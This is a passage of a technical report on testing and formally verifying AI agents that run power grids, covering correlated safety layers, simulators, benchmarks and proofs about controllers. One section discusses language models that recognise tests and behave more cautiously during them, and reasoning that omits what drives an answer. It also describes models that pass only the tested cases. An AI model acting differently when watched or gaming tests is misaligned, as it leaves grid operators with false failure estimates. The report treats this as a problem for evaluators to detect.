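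A long run of trials without a failure can eventually reduce confidence in a system. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) consider an assessor who sees a small chance, 5% in one example, that successive results tend to repeat each other. As trials without failure accumulate, the assessor's worst-case confidence in the system rises, peaks and then falls towards zero. An engineer would also see such a clean record if the tests were all easy or the marking program missed failures. In a companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), they find scenarios in which a few failures would leave the assessor more confident than none. A sensible precaution is to plant known unsafe cases among the trials and confirm that the test catches them.

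### Multiplying layers

No agent has to reach 1 in a million alone. Suppose it proposes an unsafe action 1 time in 100, and a runtime gate misses 1 unsafe proposal in 100. (The section on checking actions gives measured figures for gates.) Behind them is an automatic scheme that cuts the transfer when a line overloads, and it fails 1 time in 100. An ordinary relay would not do as the last layer, because tripping the overloaded line protects the line but not the city. If the three fail independently, harm follows from

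1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in a million

actions, which is one event in 100 years. This is very attractive for testing, because ruling out 1 in 100 takes only 299 clean trials per layer instead of 3 million for the whole system.

But suppose that 10% of the unsafe proposals come from a wrong breaker record that the gate also reads. The gate passes all of those and 1 in 100 of the rest, so its overall miss rate is

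0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109

and harm follows from 0.01 × 0.109 × 0.01, or 10.9 actions in a million. That is one event in about nine years. Nobody's measurement need have been wrong. A bench test with correct records would have found a miss rate of 1 in 100 and been right about it.

| Situation | Harmful actions per million | At 10,000 actions a year |
|---|---|---|
| All three layers fail independently | 1 | One in 100 years |
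| Wrong records cause 10% of unsafe proposals and deceive the gate | 10.9 | One in 9 years |
| The same, with the gate's other misses cut to 1 in 1,000 | 10.1 | One in 10 years |
| The same as the second row, with a separate measurement that exposes 9 in 10 wrong records | 2 | One in 50 years |
| Wrong records deceive the gate and the transfer-cutting scheme | 1,001 | Ten a year |

Making the gate ten times better at everything else gains less than a year, because its other misses are not the main problem. A separate breaker measurement gains about 40 years. The shared fault also means the last layer has to act more often. If failures were independent, the transfer-cutting scheme would act about once a year, just within the range where the per-demand column applies. The wrong records raise that to 11 times a year, so the hourly column applies.

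Hardware designers have long allowed for this. IEC 61508 treats common-cause failures as a fraction of all failures, and the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations Easy or Difficult* (2012) lists 1%, 5% and 10% among the values in its tables. But the method in IEC (2010) covers hardware-related causes, so an engineer can't use its percentages when the agent and the gate share a stale grid record or a mistaken assumption. The 10% in this example is only illustrative.

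Program versions written by separate teams do not necessarily fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program each ran on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so a second version is more likely to fail on an input where the first failed. According to *Modelling software design diversity*, by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, diversity brings some gain over a single version, but there is no agreement on how much.

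Testing can reveal a weakness that versions share, but it can hardly rule out a rare one. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, so engineers would conclude that the versions fail independently and estimate a joint failure rate hundreds of times too low.

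On the example grid, engineers can measure how often the shared fault occurs because the agent makes about 100 unsafe proposals a year. They can check each one to see whether the same wrong record also caused the gate to fail. To show with 95% confidence that this happens in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, they need 299 unsafe proposals with no such failure, which takes about three years of normal operation.

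## Testing agents in simulators and on test rigs

On a live grid, 299 unsafe proposals take about three years to arrive. A simulator can produce that many in an afternoon, and no customer loses power if the agent gets one wrong. But a simulator shows only the effects its builders modelled, so running more tests will not reveal an effect they left out.

### Four kinds of test

Engineers usually test grid equipment in stages, each more realistic and slower than the last. They start with steady-state simulation, which calculates flows and voltages after the grid has settled. It is fast enough for millions of tests, and it exposes the three-line accident if the tester includes the N-1 check.

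Dynamic simulation follows voltages, frequency and automatic controllers through the seconds after a disturbance. Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues (2026), in *PowerAgentBench-Dyn*, used it to compare ten short circuits. Only one made the grid unstable. It lasted 160 milliseconds, less than a 200-millisecond fault on another line that left the grid stable. Adding a synchronous condenser, a spinning machine that supports voltage, at point 26 of the grid restored stability. Adding a second at point 4 deepened the worst voltage dip, from 79% of nominal to 75%. A steady-state simulation would have shown neither the instability nor the dip. But even a dynamic simulation would have predicted the loss of the Virginia data centres only if somebody had modelled the rule that counts voltage dips.

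In hardware-in-the-loop tests, engineers connect real relays and controllers to a simulator that runs in real time and sends them the signals a grid would. The agent runs on the computer it will use in service. These tests can reveal mistakes caused by delays, which a simulator that carries out and confirms every command instantly would miss. For example, if the agent orders 20 MW more from a generator and the confirmation arrives late, it may repeat the order, and the generator may add 40 MW.

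The last stage of testing before a live grid uses real breakers and lines that no customer depends on, such as a disconnected bay in a substation. Engineers can check there whether the agent's command opens the intended breaker.

| Test | Side effects it can reveal | Side effects it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Steady-state simulation | Overloads, bad settled voltages, lost N-1 security | Instability, brief voltage dips, anything that depends on timing |
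| Dynamic simulation | Instability, controllers that work against each other | Faults in real communications; equipment that nobody modelled |
| Hardware in the loop | Late, lost or repeated commands; wrong units; unexpected relay trips | Faults in equipment outside the loop; errors in the records of the real grid |
| Isolated live equipment | Sticking breakers, mislabelled switches, noisy measurements | Cascades, neighbouring grids' reactions, rare weather |

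When a later stage of testing exposes a problem, engineers should add that problem to the earlier stages. For example, once they know that confirmations can arrive late, they can simulate the delay and run thousands of variations.

Other industries use a similar sequence. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run communication networks and computer systems, ranks tests by realism, with fixed written questions near the bottom, a controlled sandbox third and a live testbed fourth. It warns that a repair that looks safe as text may fail in the sandbox because another service depends on what the agent changed. The grid agent studies described below all ran in software, so they provide no evidence about the last two rows of the table.

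### What to put in the test set

A year of the operator's own records is a good start for building a simulator. The simulator should take demand, weather and equipment failures from the records and recalculate the line flows after each of the agent's actions. Testers shouldn't simply play back the recorded flows, because those resulted from what the human operators did and stop being correct as soon as the agent does something else.

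The historical record contains few serious failures, so testers add forced outages. Some should happen while the agent is working, for example after it has asked for more generation in the city but before it opens the line. An agent that carries on with its plan after the outage will fail this test.

Testers can also give the agent bad data by freezing a measurement, deleting it, or marking an open breaker as closed. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) gives a useful list of record errors for local distribution grids, including a solar unit recorded on the wrong phase, a line whose impedance is 60% higher than recorded, and a section of the grid that somebody has switched to another supply. Some tests should go outside the operating domain, for example by giving the agent measurements that are eleven seconds old when its limit is ten.

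To reach rare situations sooner, testers can select them more often than they really occur and correct for this afterwards. The method is called importance sampling. Let p be how often a situation occurs in real operation and q how often it occurs in the tests. Each failure then counts with a weight of p/q:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ_i (p_i / q_i) × fail_i

Here n is the number of tests, and fail_i is 1 if the agent broke a safety limit in test i and 0 otherwise.

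Suppose 1 decision in 1,000 comes during a storm with a line already out. The testers run 1,000 tests and make half of them storm cases. The agent fails in 10 of the 500 storm tests and in none of the 500 ordinary ones. Each storm failure has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is

(10 × 0.002) / 1,000 = 0.00002

or 1 failure in 50,000 decisions. Without the weights it would have been 1 in 100, which is 500 times too high. Ordinary sampling would have needed about 500,000 tests to find ten such failures.

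The estimate is less reliable for ordinary conditions, where each test failure has a weight of 0.999 / 0.5, or almost 2. One ordinary failure would have raised the estimate to about 1 in 500, and 500 ordinary tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above roughly 1 in 170. So the testers have learned that storms contribute about 1 failure in 50,000 decisions, but they still need a much larger test of ordinary days. They also need to know how common storms are, because if storms account for 1 decision in 200, their contribution rises to 1 failure in 10,000.

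### Grid2Op and its competitions

Researchers often test learned controllers in Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from RTE, the company that runs France's transmission grid. The simulator advances in five-minute steps. At each step, the controller sees the state of the grid and can switch lines, rearrange connections inside a substation or change generation. *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark built on Grid2Op, lists the simulator's features, including AC power flow, line ratings, limits on how fast generators can change output, and waiting times before a disconnected line can be reconnected. Grid2Op also disconnects any line that stays overloaded for too long, so cascading failures can develop. But each step is a steady-state calculation, so the simulator doesn't show instability that develops within seconds.

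RTE and its partners use Grid2Op for a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 edition, which tested controllers on 24 hidden week-long scenarios. A run ended as soon as any customer demand went unmet, so a controller couldn't keep the grid running by cutting off customers. On one track, a program called the opponent disconnected one of the most heavily loaded lines at random times. This is a reasonable test for lost N-1 security, since a controller that has used up its margin will probably fail when the opponent disconnects a line.

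For each week, a controller scored 0 if it did no better than one that never acted, 80 if it survived, and up to 100 if it also cut operating costs. The winner, from the Chinese technology company Baidu, averaged 59.26 on the track with the opponent. Nobody earned points for cutting costs. Nine of the 24 weeks went unfinished, nearly all of them in winter, when demand is high. The organisers chose the weeks to cover varied problems and the opponent chose its lines on purpose, so these scores are not failure rates.

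The 2023 edition added a score for warnings. A controller had to raise an alert when it expected to be unable to cope with losing a line within the next hour. According to the winner Artelys's own account, *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), these alerts decided the result. The runner-up was slightly better at running the grid and clearly better at using renewable power, but it scored 49 for its alerts against Artelys's 61. An operator would probably also prefer the Artelys controller, because a warning before a failure gives someone time to take over.

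### A learned controller with a safety shield

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (April 2026), Malik tested a learned controller in the Grid2Op simulator with and without a safety shield. The shield simulates each proposed action one step ahead and blocks it if a power line would exceed its limit. Each run lasts at most 200 five-minute steps, or just under 17 hours of simulated time. Malik also tested a controller with an additional layer that chooses broader goals.

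| Conditions | Controller | Runs | Average steps survived | Average peak line loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | No shield | 30 | 164.3 | 92% |
| Normal | Shield | 30 | 187.6 | 89% |
| Forced line outage | No shield | 20 | 50.35 | 121% |
| Forced line outage | Shield | 20 | 158.0 | 114% |
| Forced line outage | Shield and goal-setting layer | 20 | 200.0 | 85% |

The shield seems to help, especially after an outage, but the 114% shows that it didn't keep the lines within their ratings. According to the paper's appendix, the controllers could only disconnect a single line or do nothing, and the shield replaces a refused action with doing nothing. A line that an outage has already overloaded then stays overloaded.

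In normal conditions, a controller that picked actions at random behind the shield survived only 102 steps, fewer than the trained controller without a shield. The likely reason is that, as in the three-line accident, each disconnection passed a check of the next five minutes, but together the disconnections used up the grid's margin.

The study has no result for a controller that never acts. This is a serious gap because nearly every available action disconnects a line, so the perfect score in the last row might come mostly from leaving the grid alone. The competitions avoid this problem by giving inaction a score of zero. In a test on a larger grid, all four versions of the controller survived the full 200 steps, including the one without a shield or goal-setting layer, so that test was too easy to separate them. The paper still contains a drafting note about inserting its charts, which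 suggests nobody checked the final text very carefully.

Even if the numbers are right, they are weak evidence about rare failures. Like the delivery drone's 20 flights, 20 outages without a collapse are consistent with a failure rate of almost 14%. Average survival also doesn't show how many runs collapsed. An average of 187.6 steps could mean that two runs collapsed almost immediately or that all 30 ended slightly early, and Malik doesn't say which. An operator would want to know, since a blackout in the first ten minutes is very different from one in the seventeenth hour.

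### Tests of language model agents

GridDebugAgent, which Rojas and colleagues built on OpenAI's older model GPT-4o, tries to repair a simulated grid after a failure. It inspects the grid, makes a change, runs a power-flow solver and repeats until the grid is within all voltage and line limits or it runs out of turns. The test set had 13 scenarios on each of three small grids.

| Grid | Fully repaired | Limit violations before and after |
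|---|---|---|
| 14 connection points | 8 of 13 | 48 → 8 |
| 30 connection points | 6 of 13 | 128 → 67 |
| 57 connection points | 3 of 13 | 321 → 162 |

The agent made 17 of the 39 repairs. The same model made three when it had no solver and only one attempt. The scoring program reran the power flow on the finished grid, so the agent couldn't raise its score just by claiming success.

The agent's tools also let it cut customers' demand, but the published scores count only the remaining violations, so a repair that blacks out a district can score as well as one that adjusts a generator. The scoring also did not check N-1 security. To test for side effects, Rojas and colleagues would need to report the megawatts disconnected and the margin left after each repair.

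Results also got worse as the grids grew. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems* (2026) puts the largest grids in published agent studies at about 100 to 200 connection points, compared with about 10,000 for a large transmission operator. The paper extends testing to 100,000 connection points.

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents find dangerous pairs of outages. The test grid has 46 lines and transformers, which makes 1,035 pairs. An agent may simulate 80 of them and must then report the 20 worst. An evaluator that the agent can't see or query has already calculated the severity of all 1,035. It gives credit only for pairs that the agent both simulated and reported.

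| Method | Share of the 20 worst pairs found and reported |
|---|---|
| Try the most heavily loaded lines first | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 8% |
| Random choice | 8% |
| Command-R | 2% |

The best language model did worse than a one-line rule. Its results had a standard deviation of 21 percentage points across the eight versions of the grid. Command-R found 13% of the worst pairs but usually failed to submit its report, which would matter as much in a control room as it did in the test.

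The benchmark's measure of the dangerous cases an agent leaves out needs adjusting. Mylonas and colleagues class 52 pairs as dangerous but allow only 20 in the report, so even a perfect agent would miss 62% of the dangerous pairs. The pilot also uses DC equations, so no agent could find a voltage problem.

On the dynamic benchmark, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the worst short circuits and tested remedies correctly in all ten runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in seven. Ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a failure rate of about 26%. In a second task, agents had to repair the settings of a solar plant's controller. Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues gave no credit for a repair that changed anything beyond four permitted settings. That is a good rule for measuring side effects, but the test software blocked all other changes, and the researchers don't report how often the models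 attempted one.

The US Department of Energy and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory have built Stormbreaker, a more flexible testbed for language models and agents in power systems and operational technology. The department's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two methods but gives no results. In configuration transfer, testers change one component, such as the instructions or the tools, and measure the difference. Qu and colleagues did something similar when they ran the same model in different agent programs. In limit discovery, testers make a scenario harder until the agent fails. On the three-line grid, they might raise the transfer in small steps from 160 MW and note the level at which the agent first approves an unsafe outage.

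### What to measure besides success

Testers need to measure both how often an agent approves unsafe requests and how often it rejects safe ones, because an agent can avoid the first error by rejecting everything and the second by approving everything. Each rate needs its own denominator. Xia calculates unsafe approvals as a share of unsafe requests, and false rejections as a share of safe requests. If 100 of 1,000 requests are unsafe and an agent approves five of those 100, its unsafe-approval rate is 5%, whereas dividing by all 1,000 requests would give only 0.5%.

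| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Unsafe-action rate | Unsafe requests carried out, divided by all unsafe requests |
| Needless refusals | Safe requests refused, divided by all safe requests |
| Severity | How far and how long each limit was exceeded, and the megawatts of customers lost |
| Recovery | Time from a disturbance until the grid is within limits and N-1 secure again |
| Admitted failure | Unsolved cases in which the agent says it has failed, divided by all unsolved cases |
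| Consistency | Scenarios that the agent passes in every one of several repeated runs |

Severity needs a worst case as well as an average, because an average over one blackout and a hundred brief overloads of 1% can hide the blackout. The last two measures come from Rojas and colleagues. Consistency is stricter than it looks, because an agent with an independent 90% chance of passing each run has only a 35% chance of passing ten in a row.

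Testing agents repeatedly in the same situations is no substitute for testing them in new ones. Xia reports that three Claude models, tested against two kinds of falsified data, caused no violations in 174 unsafe requests, and puts the upper limit on their failure rate at 2.1%. But those requests came from only 29 grid situations. If results for the same situation tend to match across models and attacks, the limit is closer to 12%.

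### How a good test result can be wrong

A controller may learn the quirks of its simulator. In 2023, the competition organisers moved Artelys's agent to an unfamiliar, more realistic simulator, and its score fell from 66.24 to 61.74. Retraining recovered about a third of the loss. A drop like this is a warning sign, as is a gap between the simulator's predictions and meter readings from past switching operations, which an engineer can check before testing any agent. The remedy is to correct the model where its predictions differ from the readings, then repeat the important tests on a second simulator and with line ratings and reactances varied within their known uncertainty.

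Developers can easily tune an agent to its test set by accident. In the 2020 competition, teams could submit controllers repeatedly and see their scores on a practice set, and they made more than 2,700 submissions. Marot and colleagues then ran the final versions on new weeks. Most of the best teams scored about the same as before, but one lost 10 points. Engineers who fix an agent after each failed test and rerun the same tests are also tuning it to those tests. They should keep a final set that nobody uses until the agent is finished. This set should consist of whole weeks, because neighbouring five-minute steps are nearly identical, and splitting them between the two sets would put near-copies of the final tests in the development data. A language model's training data may also include the standard test grids, so Rojas and colleagues randomly changed the loads and generator settings in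 their power-flow tests.

A grader can share the agent's mistakes if both use the same network model. If the two never disagree, even after a tester deliberately corrupts the records, that is a sign of this problem. Xia's test design avoids it by giving the agent the operator's version of the grid, which may contain errors, and the grader a hidden version that represents the truth.

Hiding the evaluator is not enough if it shares a grid model with the agent's tools. PowerAgentBench-SS hides its evaluator, but the evaluator uses the same DC equations and grid data as the agent's tools. Grid2Op has a milder form of this problem. All of the top ten teams in 2020 tried out actions in its built-in preview before choosing one. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023) notes that the preview is not fully accurate because it relies on forecasts. The preview's lines and breakers still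 match those in the simulated grid. Malik's shield makes a similar check with the simulator's own model. These results therefore show how a controller copes with uncertain demand, but not what happens when its model of the grid is wrong.

Graders can have ordinary bugs too. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), which covers 41 types of task, treats any task that every agent fails as suspect. This rule exposed a bug that the grader's own consistency checks had missed. It wouldn't expose a grader that passes unsafe actions, so testers still need to plant known unsafe cases.

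The last problem is specific to language models, which can sometimes detect that they are being tested. The clues might be a textbook grid, numbers that are all round, or an unusually neat emergency. If the model then acts more cautiously, the test underestimates its failure rate. Suppose a model breaks a limit in 1 of 100 real decisions, but recognises 80% of tests and breaks no limits in those. Testers will measure 1 failure in 500, and running more tests of the same kind won't correct the figure.

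A remark in a model's written reasoning that the situation looks like a test is one sign that it may have recognised the test. The absence of such a remark proves little, since a model needn't write down everything that affects its answer. A better check is to give the model the same decision in an obviously artificial form and in a realistic one. If it behaves better in the artificial form, testers should discard the artificial result and build their tests from real control-room records, with the instructions, equipment names, tools and delays that the agent will have in service. Then, before the agent has permission to act, they can compare its rate of unsafe proposals in these tests with its rate on live data.

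An agent can also make the opposite mistake and take a real system for a simulation, as may have happened at PocketOS. An agent that does this on a real grid may act more boldly than it did in any test. Testers should include cases where the agent has reason to think nothing is at stake, and fail it if it becomes less careful.

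## Proving limits on an agent's behaviour by formal verification

Even three million simulated trials leave out almost every situation an agent could meet, because demand at each point of a grid can take any value in a range. Formal verification covers the whole range at once. It is a mathematical proof that a model of a system meets a stated property for every input in a stated range. For a learned controller f, which turns measurements x into commands, the property has the form

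f(x) ∈ F for every x ∈ X

where X is the range of inputs and F is the set of acceptable commands. If the proof succeeds, X contains no rare bad input for a heatwave to produce or an attacker to find. Engineers can also add the grid's equations to f. F then becomes a set of acceptable grid states, such as those with every line within its rating.

The proof covers nothing outside X, and F contains only the limits that somebody wrote down. A controller proven never to overload a line could still cause the three-line accident at 300 MW, where no line was overloaded.

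### A controller small enough to check by hand

Most of the neural networks that engineers verify use a simple function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a tiny controller reads the loading of a line, x, from 0 (empty) to 1 (full), and orders a battery to supply

y = 50 × ReLU(x − 0.2) + 50 × ReLU(0.6 − x)

megawatts. The battery's cable can carry 55 MW, so the engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 55.

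The simplest method finds the largest possible value of each term and adds them. The first term is at most 50 × 0.8 = 40 MW and the second at most 50 × 0.6 = 30 MW, which gives a bound of 70 MW. This bound doesn't prove that the controller is safe, but it doesn't show that the controller is dangerous either, because the first term peaks at x = 1 and the second at x = 0, so they can't both peak at once.

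Splitting the range at x = 0.6 removes most of the problem.

| Range of x | First term at most | Second term at most | Bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 40 MW | 30 MW | 70 MW |
| 0 to 0.6 | 20 MW | 30 MW | 50 MW |
| 0.6 to 1 | 40 MW | 0 MW | 40 MW |

Every x lies in one of the two smaller ranges, so y never exceeds 50 MW and the limit holds. The true maximum is 40 MW, at x = 1. If the cable could carry only 45 MW, the engineers would have to split again at x = 0.2, which lowers the 50 MW bound to 40. Splitting a range and bounding each piece is called branch and bound.

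### Exact encoding

Another method finds the true maximum directly. It rewrites the network as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some of the variables must be whole numbers. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, set out the usual encoding. Take a ReLU whose input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Call its output h, and add a switch b that is either 0 or 1. Then require

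h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u × b, h ≤ z − l × (1 − b)

When b is 1, the second and fourth conditions force h to equal z. When b is 0, the first and third force h to be zero. The four conditions therefore reproduce the ReLU exactly, and a standard solver can search for the x and the switch settings that make y largest.

The battery controller has two switches, which gives four possible settings. With both on, x lies between 0.2 and 0.6 and y is always 20 MW. With only the first on, x is at least 0.6 and y reaches 40 MW. With only the second on, x is at most 0.2 and y reaches 30 MW. The switches can't both be off, since x would have to be below 0.2 and above 0.6. The solver returns 40 MW and the input that causes it.

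Each extra neuron can double the number of settings, so a network with three layers of 75 neurons has up to 2^225, or about 5 × 10^67. Solvers rule out most settings without trying them, but Giraud and colleagues still consider exact encoding practical only for moderately sized networks with linear limits. The nonlinear equations of AC power flow make the problem even harder.

### Bounding with straight lines

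Larger networks need a cheaper bound, and the leading tool for finding one is a program called α,β-CROWN. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines and carries the lines through the network. For an input z between l and u, the upper line is

ReLU(z) ≤ u × (z − l) / (u − l)

In the battery controller, z runs from −0.2 to 0.8 for the first neuron and from −0.4 to 0.6 for the second. The upper lines work out as 0.8x and 0.6(1 − x), so

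y ≤ 50 × 0.8x + 50 × 0.6(1 − x) = 30 + 10x ≤ 40

This gives the true maximum without any splitting, because the lines preserve the fact that both neurons take the same input x, which the simple method lost.

In real networks, the gap between a ReLU and the lines that bound it grows from layer to layer, so the final bound may be far too high. The α in the program's name refers to slopes that it adjusts to tighten the bound, and the β refers to multipliers it uses when it splits a neuron into its "on" and "off" cases. According to Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once.

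The program returns "verified", "falsified" (with an input that breaks the limit) or "unknown". With enough computing time, branch and bound would settle every unknown case, but engineers usually have to stop it earlier. They should then treat the limit as unproved, even if the controller did well in tests.

### Networks trained to be provable

Giraud and colleagues applied these tools to AC optimal power flow, the task of finding the cheapest generator settings that meet demand within the grid's limits. Neural networks can approximate the answer thousands of times faster than a conventional solver, but their answers may break a limit. They used four test grids, the largest with 793 connection points, and networks with three hidden layers of 75 to 250 neurons. Demand at each point ranged from 60% to 100% of nominal.

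During training, the researchers used a fast version of the program to calculate an upper bound on how badly the network could break each limit anywhere in that range. They added the average of these bounds to the penalty that training minimises. After training, they ran the full program for up to 100 or 300 seconds to calculate tighter bounds.

The table shows voltage results from networks that predict the voltage at every point. A violation of 0.05 means a voltage is beyond its limit by 5% of its nominal value.

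| Connection points | Worst violation in 5,000 tests, with the penalty | Proved ceiling, ordinary training | Proved ceiling, with the penalty | Training time, without and with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.00 | 3.44 | 0.13 | 1.4 and 1.6 hours |
| 118 | 0.02 | 1.32 | 0.38 | 1.3 and 1.5 hours |
| 300 | 0.08 | 2.73 | 0.37 | 5.9 and 8.0 hours |
| 793 | 0.05 | 53.0 | 0.35 | 19.9 and 28.3 hours |

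A ceiling of 53 times the nominal voltage reflects the looseness of the bound more than the network's behaviour. The drop from 53.0 to 0.35 is therefore mostly an improvement in what the researchers could prove, but the worst violation in the tests on that grid rose from 0.01 to 0.05.

Giraud and colleagues describe all the limits as verified, meaning that they proved a ceiling on how far the networks can violate each one, even where that ceiling is above zero. For line flows, the ceiling fell to zero on the smallest grid, which proves that no line exceeds its rating in the predicted state, but it stayed above zero on the other three. The ceiling of 0.35 for voltage is too high for a control room, where the permitted band might be only 0.1 wide, and the researchers agree that it may need to come down. Averaging the penalties also leaves some limits with much higher ceilings than others. On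 the 118-point grid, the ceiling was below 0.5% of capacity for over 70% of the generator limits but 10.83% for one generator. Generator settings, unlike voltages and line flows, are easy to cut back to their limits before anyone sends them.

A more basic difficulty is that the voltages a neural network predicts imply a demand at each point that doesn't quite match the real demand. On the 793-point grid, the match at individual points averaged only 84.9% for ordinary power and 72.0% for reactive power. The real grid would therefore settle into a somewhat different state from the one predicted, and the proof doesn't cover that state.

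The study also tried networks that predict only the generator settings and leave the rest to a power-flow solver. These match demand exactly, but the solver refines its answer over repeated steps, and the verification program can't carry its bounds through those steps, so it can't prove anything about line flows. Giraud and colleagues hope to make such proofs possible by finding provable bounds on the solver's answer.

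None of these proofs covers N-1 security, because the limits apply to the intact grid. An engineer would have to repeat the proof for every possible outage.

### Proofs about a sequence of actions

A controller can keep every command within its limits and still drive the grid into an unsafe state over an hour. Proving that it won't requires a model of the closed loop, in which each command changes the grid and the grid's new state determines the next command.

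Suppose a controller measures a voltage error x once a minute, as a percentage of nominal, and corrects half of it. Meanwhile, changes in demand shift the voltage by d, which is at most 1 point in either direction:

next x = x − 0.5x + d

The safety limit is ±5. Engineers have three main ways to prove that the error stays within it.

Reachability analysis calculates every state the system could get into. If the error starts within ±4, it is within ±3 after one minute, ±2.5 after two and ±2.25 after three. This proves safety for as many minutes as the engineers calculate.

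A barrier function lets engineers prove with a single check that a limit holds for all future time. Here it can be B(x) = 5 − |x|, which is zero or more exactly when the error x is within its limit. The engineers have to show that if B is not negative now, it won't be negative a minute later. If the error is 5, the largest permitted, the next error is at most 0.5 × 5 + 1 = 3.5, so the error can never cross the limit.

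A Lyapunov function proves that the system settles. It must be zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. With V(x) = x² and constant demand, each step cuts V to a quarter of its previous value, so the error shrinks towards zero. When demand changes, the error settles within ±2.

These proofs are easy only because the example has one variable and a simple formula. Even here, a proof fails if the program treats the measured error and the correction as unrelated. An error of ±4 and a correction of ±2 then add up to ±6, and changes in demand widen the range to ±7. After one minute the calculated range is outside the limit, although the real error is shrinking. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, call this the dependency problem. In one of their examples, a proof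 requires that a quantity never be positive. The proof fails when the quantity is written in a form that gives bounds of −5.75 and 1.5, but succeeds when an equivalent form gives bounds of −5 and 0.

Measurements can also be wrong. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) treats measurement errors as the choices of an opponent who always picks the worst one within a stated size. If the voltage reading may be off by 1 point, the correction may be off by 0.5, which raises the largest next error from 3.5 to 4. This is still safe. A wrong breaker record is harder to include because it changes the equation instead of adding a small error to x.

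Nobody can write down a suitable barrier or Lyapunov function for a real grid by hand, so researchers train a second neural network to act as one and then verify that it meets the required conditions. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, Ammann argues that this may work where an ordinary proof that a neural network keeps a grid stable would be infeasible. Finding such a function is hard, but checking it is much easier, so AI can search for one and a small trusted program can check it.

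Scale is still a serious limit. Harapanahalli and colleagues trained and certified a controller for a simulated drone in under ten minutes. The drone has 10 state variables, and their method checks 2^10, or 1,024, combinations. Each further variable doubles that number. The 793-point grid has 88 generators, and if each needs only two variables, an angle and a speed, the same check would take about 10^53 combinations. The proof applies only while the drone stays inside a certain region, and it doesn't show that the drone will stay there. Lin and colleagues demonstrated their method on a taxiing aircraft with three state variables and on a rover. They chose it because approximate methods that need less computation can fail to certify a safe system.

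Giraud and colleagues could handle 793 points because they checked one decision at a time and each limit depended on only a few of the network's outputs.

### What to prove about a language model agent

α,β-CROWN can represent transformers, the kind of network behind language models, so in principle an engineer could feed it a whole model. Size is the first obstacle. The largest network in the optimal-power-flow study had 750 hidden neurons and already strained the method, while large language models have billions of adjustable numbers. A supplier may not let the utility see those numbers anyway.

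The property to be verified is just as hard to write down. A program can split a numeric range, such as demand between 60% and 100% of nominal, and check each half, but nobody has a formula for every request an operator might type or every reply that would be safe in the circumstances.

Engineers can avoid both obstacles by assuming that the model may send any command at any moment, and proving limits on the ordinary software around it. One such limit is that no line may be live while a crew is working on it. The switching interface of the three-line grid accepts four commands for each line: open, close, issue a work permit and cancel the permit. It refuses to close a line that has a permit. A checking program can try every command in every state that the system can reach. It soon finds a failure, because the interface allows a permit to be issued for a line that is already closed and therefore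 live.

The engineers add a second rule, that the interface issues permits only for open lines. Each line now has three reachable states, so the grid has 27, with 12 possible commands in each. None of the 324 combinations leads to a live line with an open permit. The result holds whatever the language model writes, even after the supplier replaces the model.

But the agent could cancel the permit while the crew is still at work and then close the line. The proof would still hold, because it assumes that no permit means no crew. Letting only the crew cancel a permit would fix this, but someone has to think of adding that rule.

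A language model can also write control code in advance, and that code then runs the system. Engineers can verify the code without having to trust the model that wrote it. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Dalrymple describes code that comes with a proof, which a small trusted program checks. The proof has to cover every case, whereas a model can pass a set of tests by handling only the tested cases. The HACMS programme, run by the American military's research agency DARPA, is a good precedent. Ammann reports that its verified software components, running on real systems including a manned helicopter, withstood sustained attack by testers.

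Engineers must also specify what the code has to achieve, because code that never switches anything satisfies the rule "never cause an overload by switching". The same kind of proof can cover the software of a runtime gate, which the next section discusses.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues turned this approach into a general proposal with three parts in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification within the world model.

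The case for using formal verification in power grids rests mainly on the weaknesses of testing. Dalrymple (2025), in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, notes that tests can miss a rare combination of conditions, such as a transformer overheating in a heatwave just as clouds cut solar output. Fixing one problem can also cause another. If engineers forbid an agent to shut down a power station when demand is high, the rule may block an emergency shutdown that the station needs. Dalrymple's further claim that testing can't provide quantitative guarantees is slightly overstated, since enough trials without a failure do put a bound on the failure rate under similar conditions.

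The main objection is that nobody has proved the world model or the specification. On a grid, the world model is a network model that may show an open breaker as closed, and the specification is a list of limits that probably has gaps. A simple inequality shows how much this matters:

chance of harm ≤ chance of harm if the model is right + chance that the model is wrong

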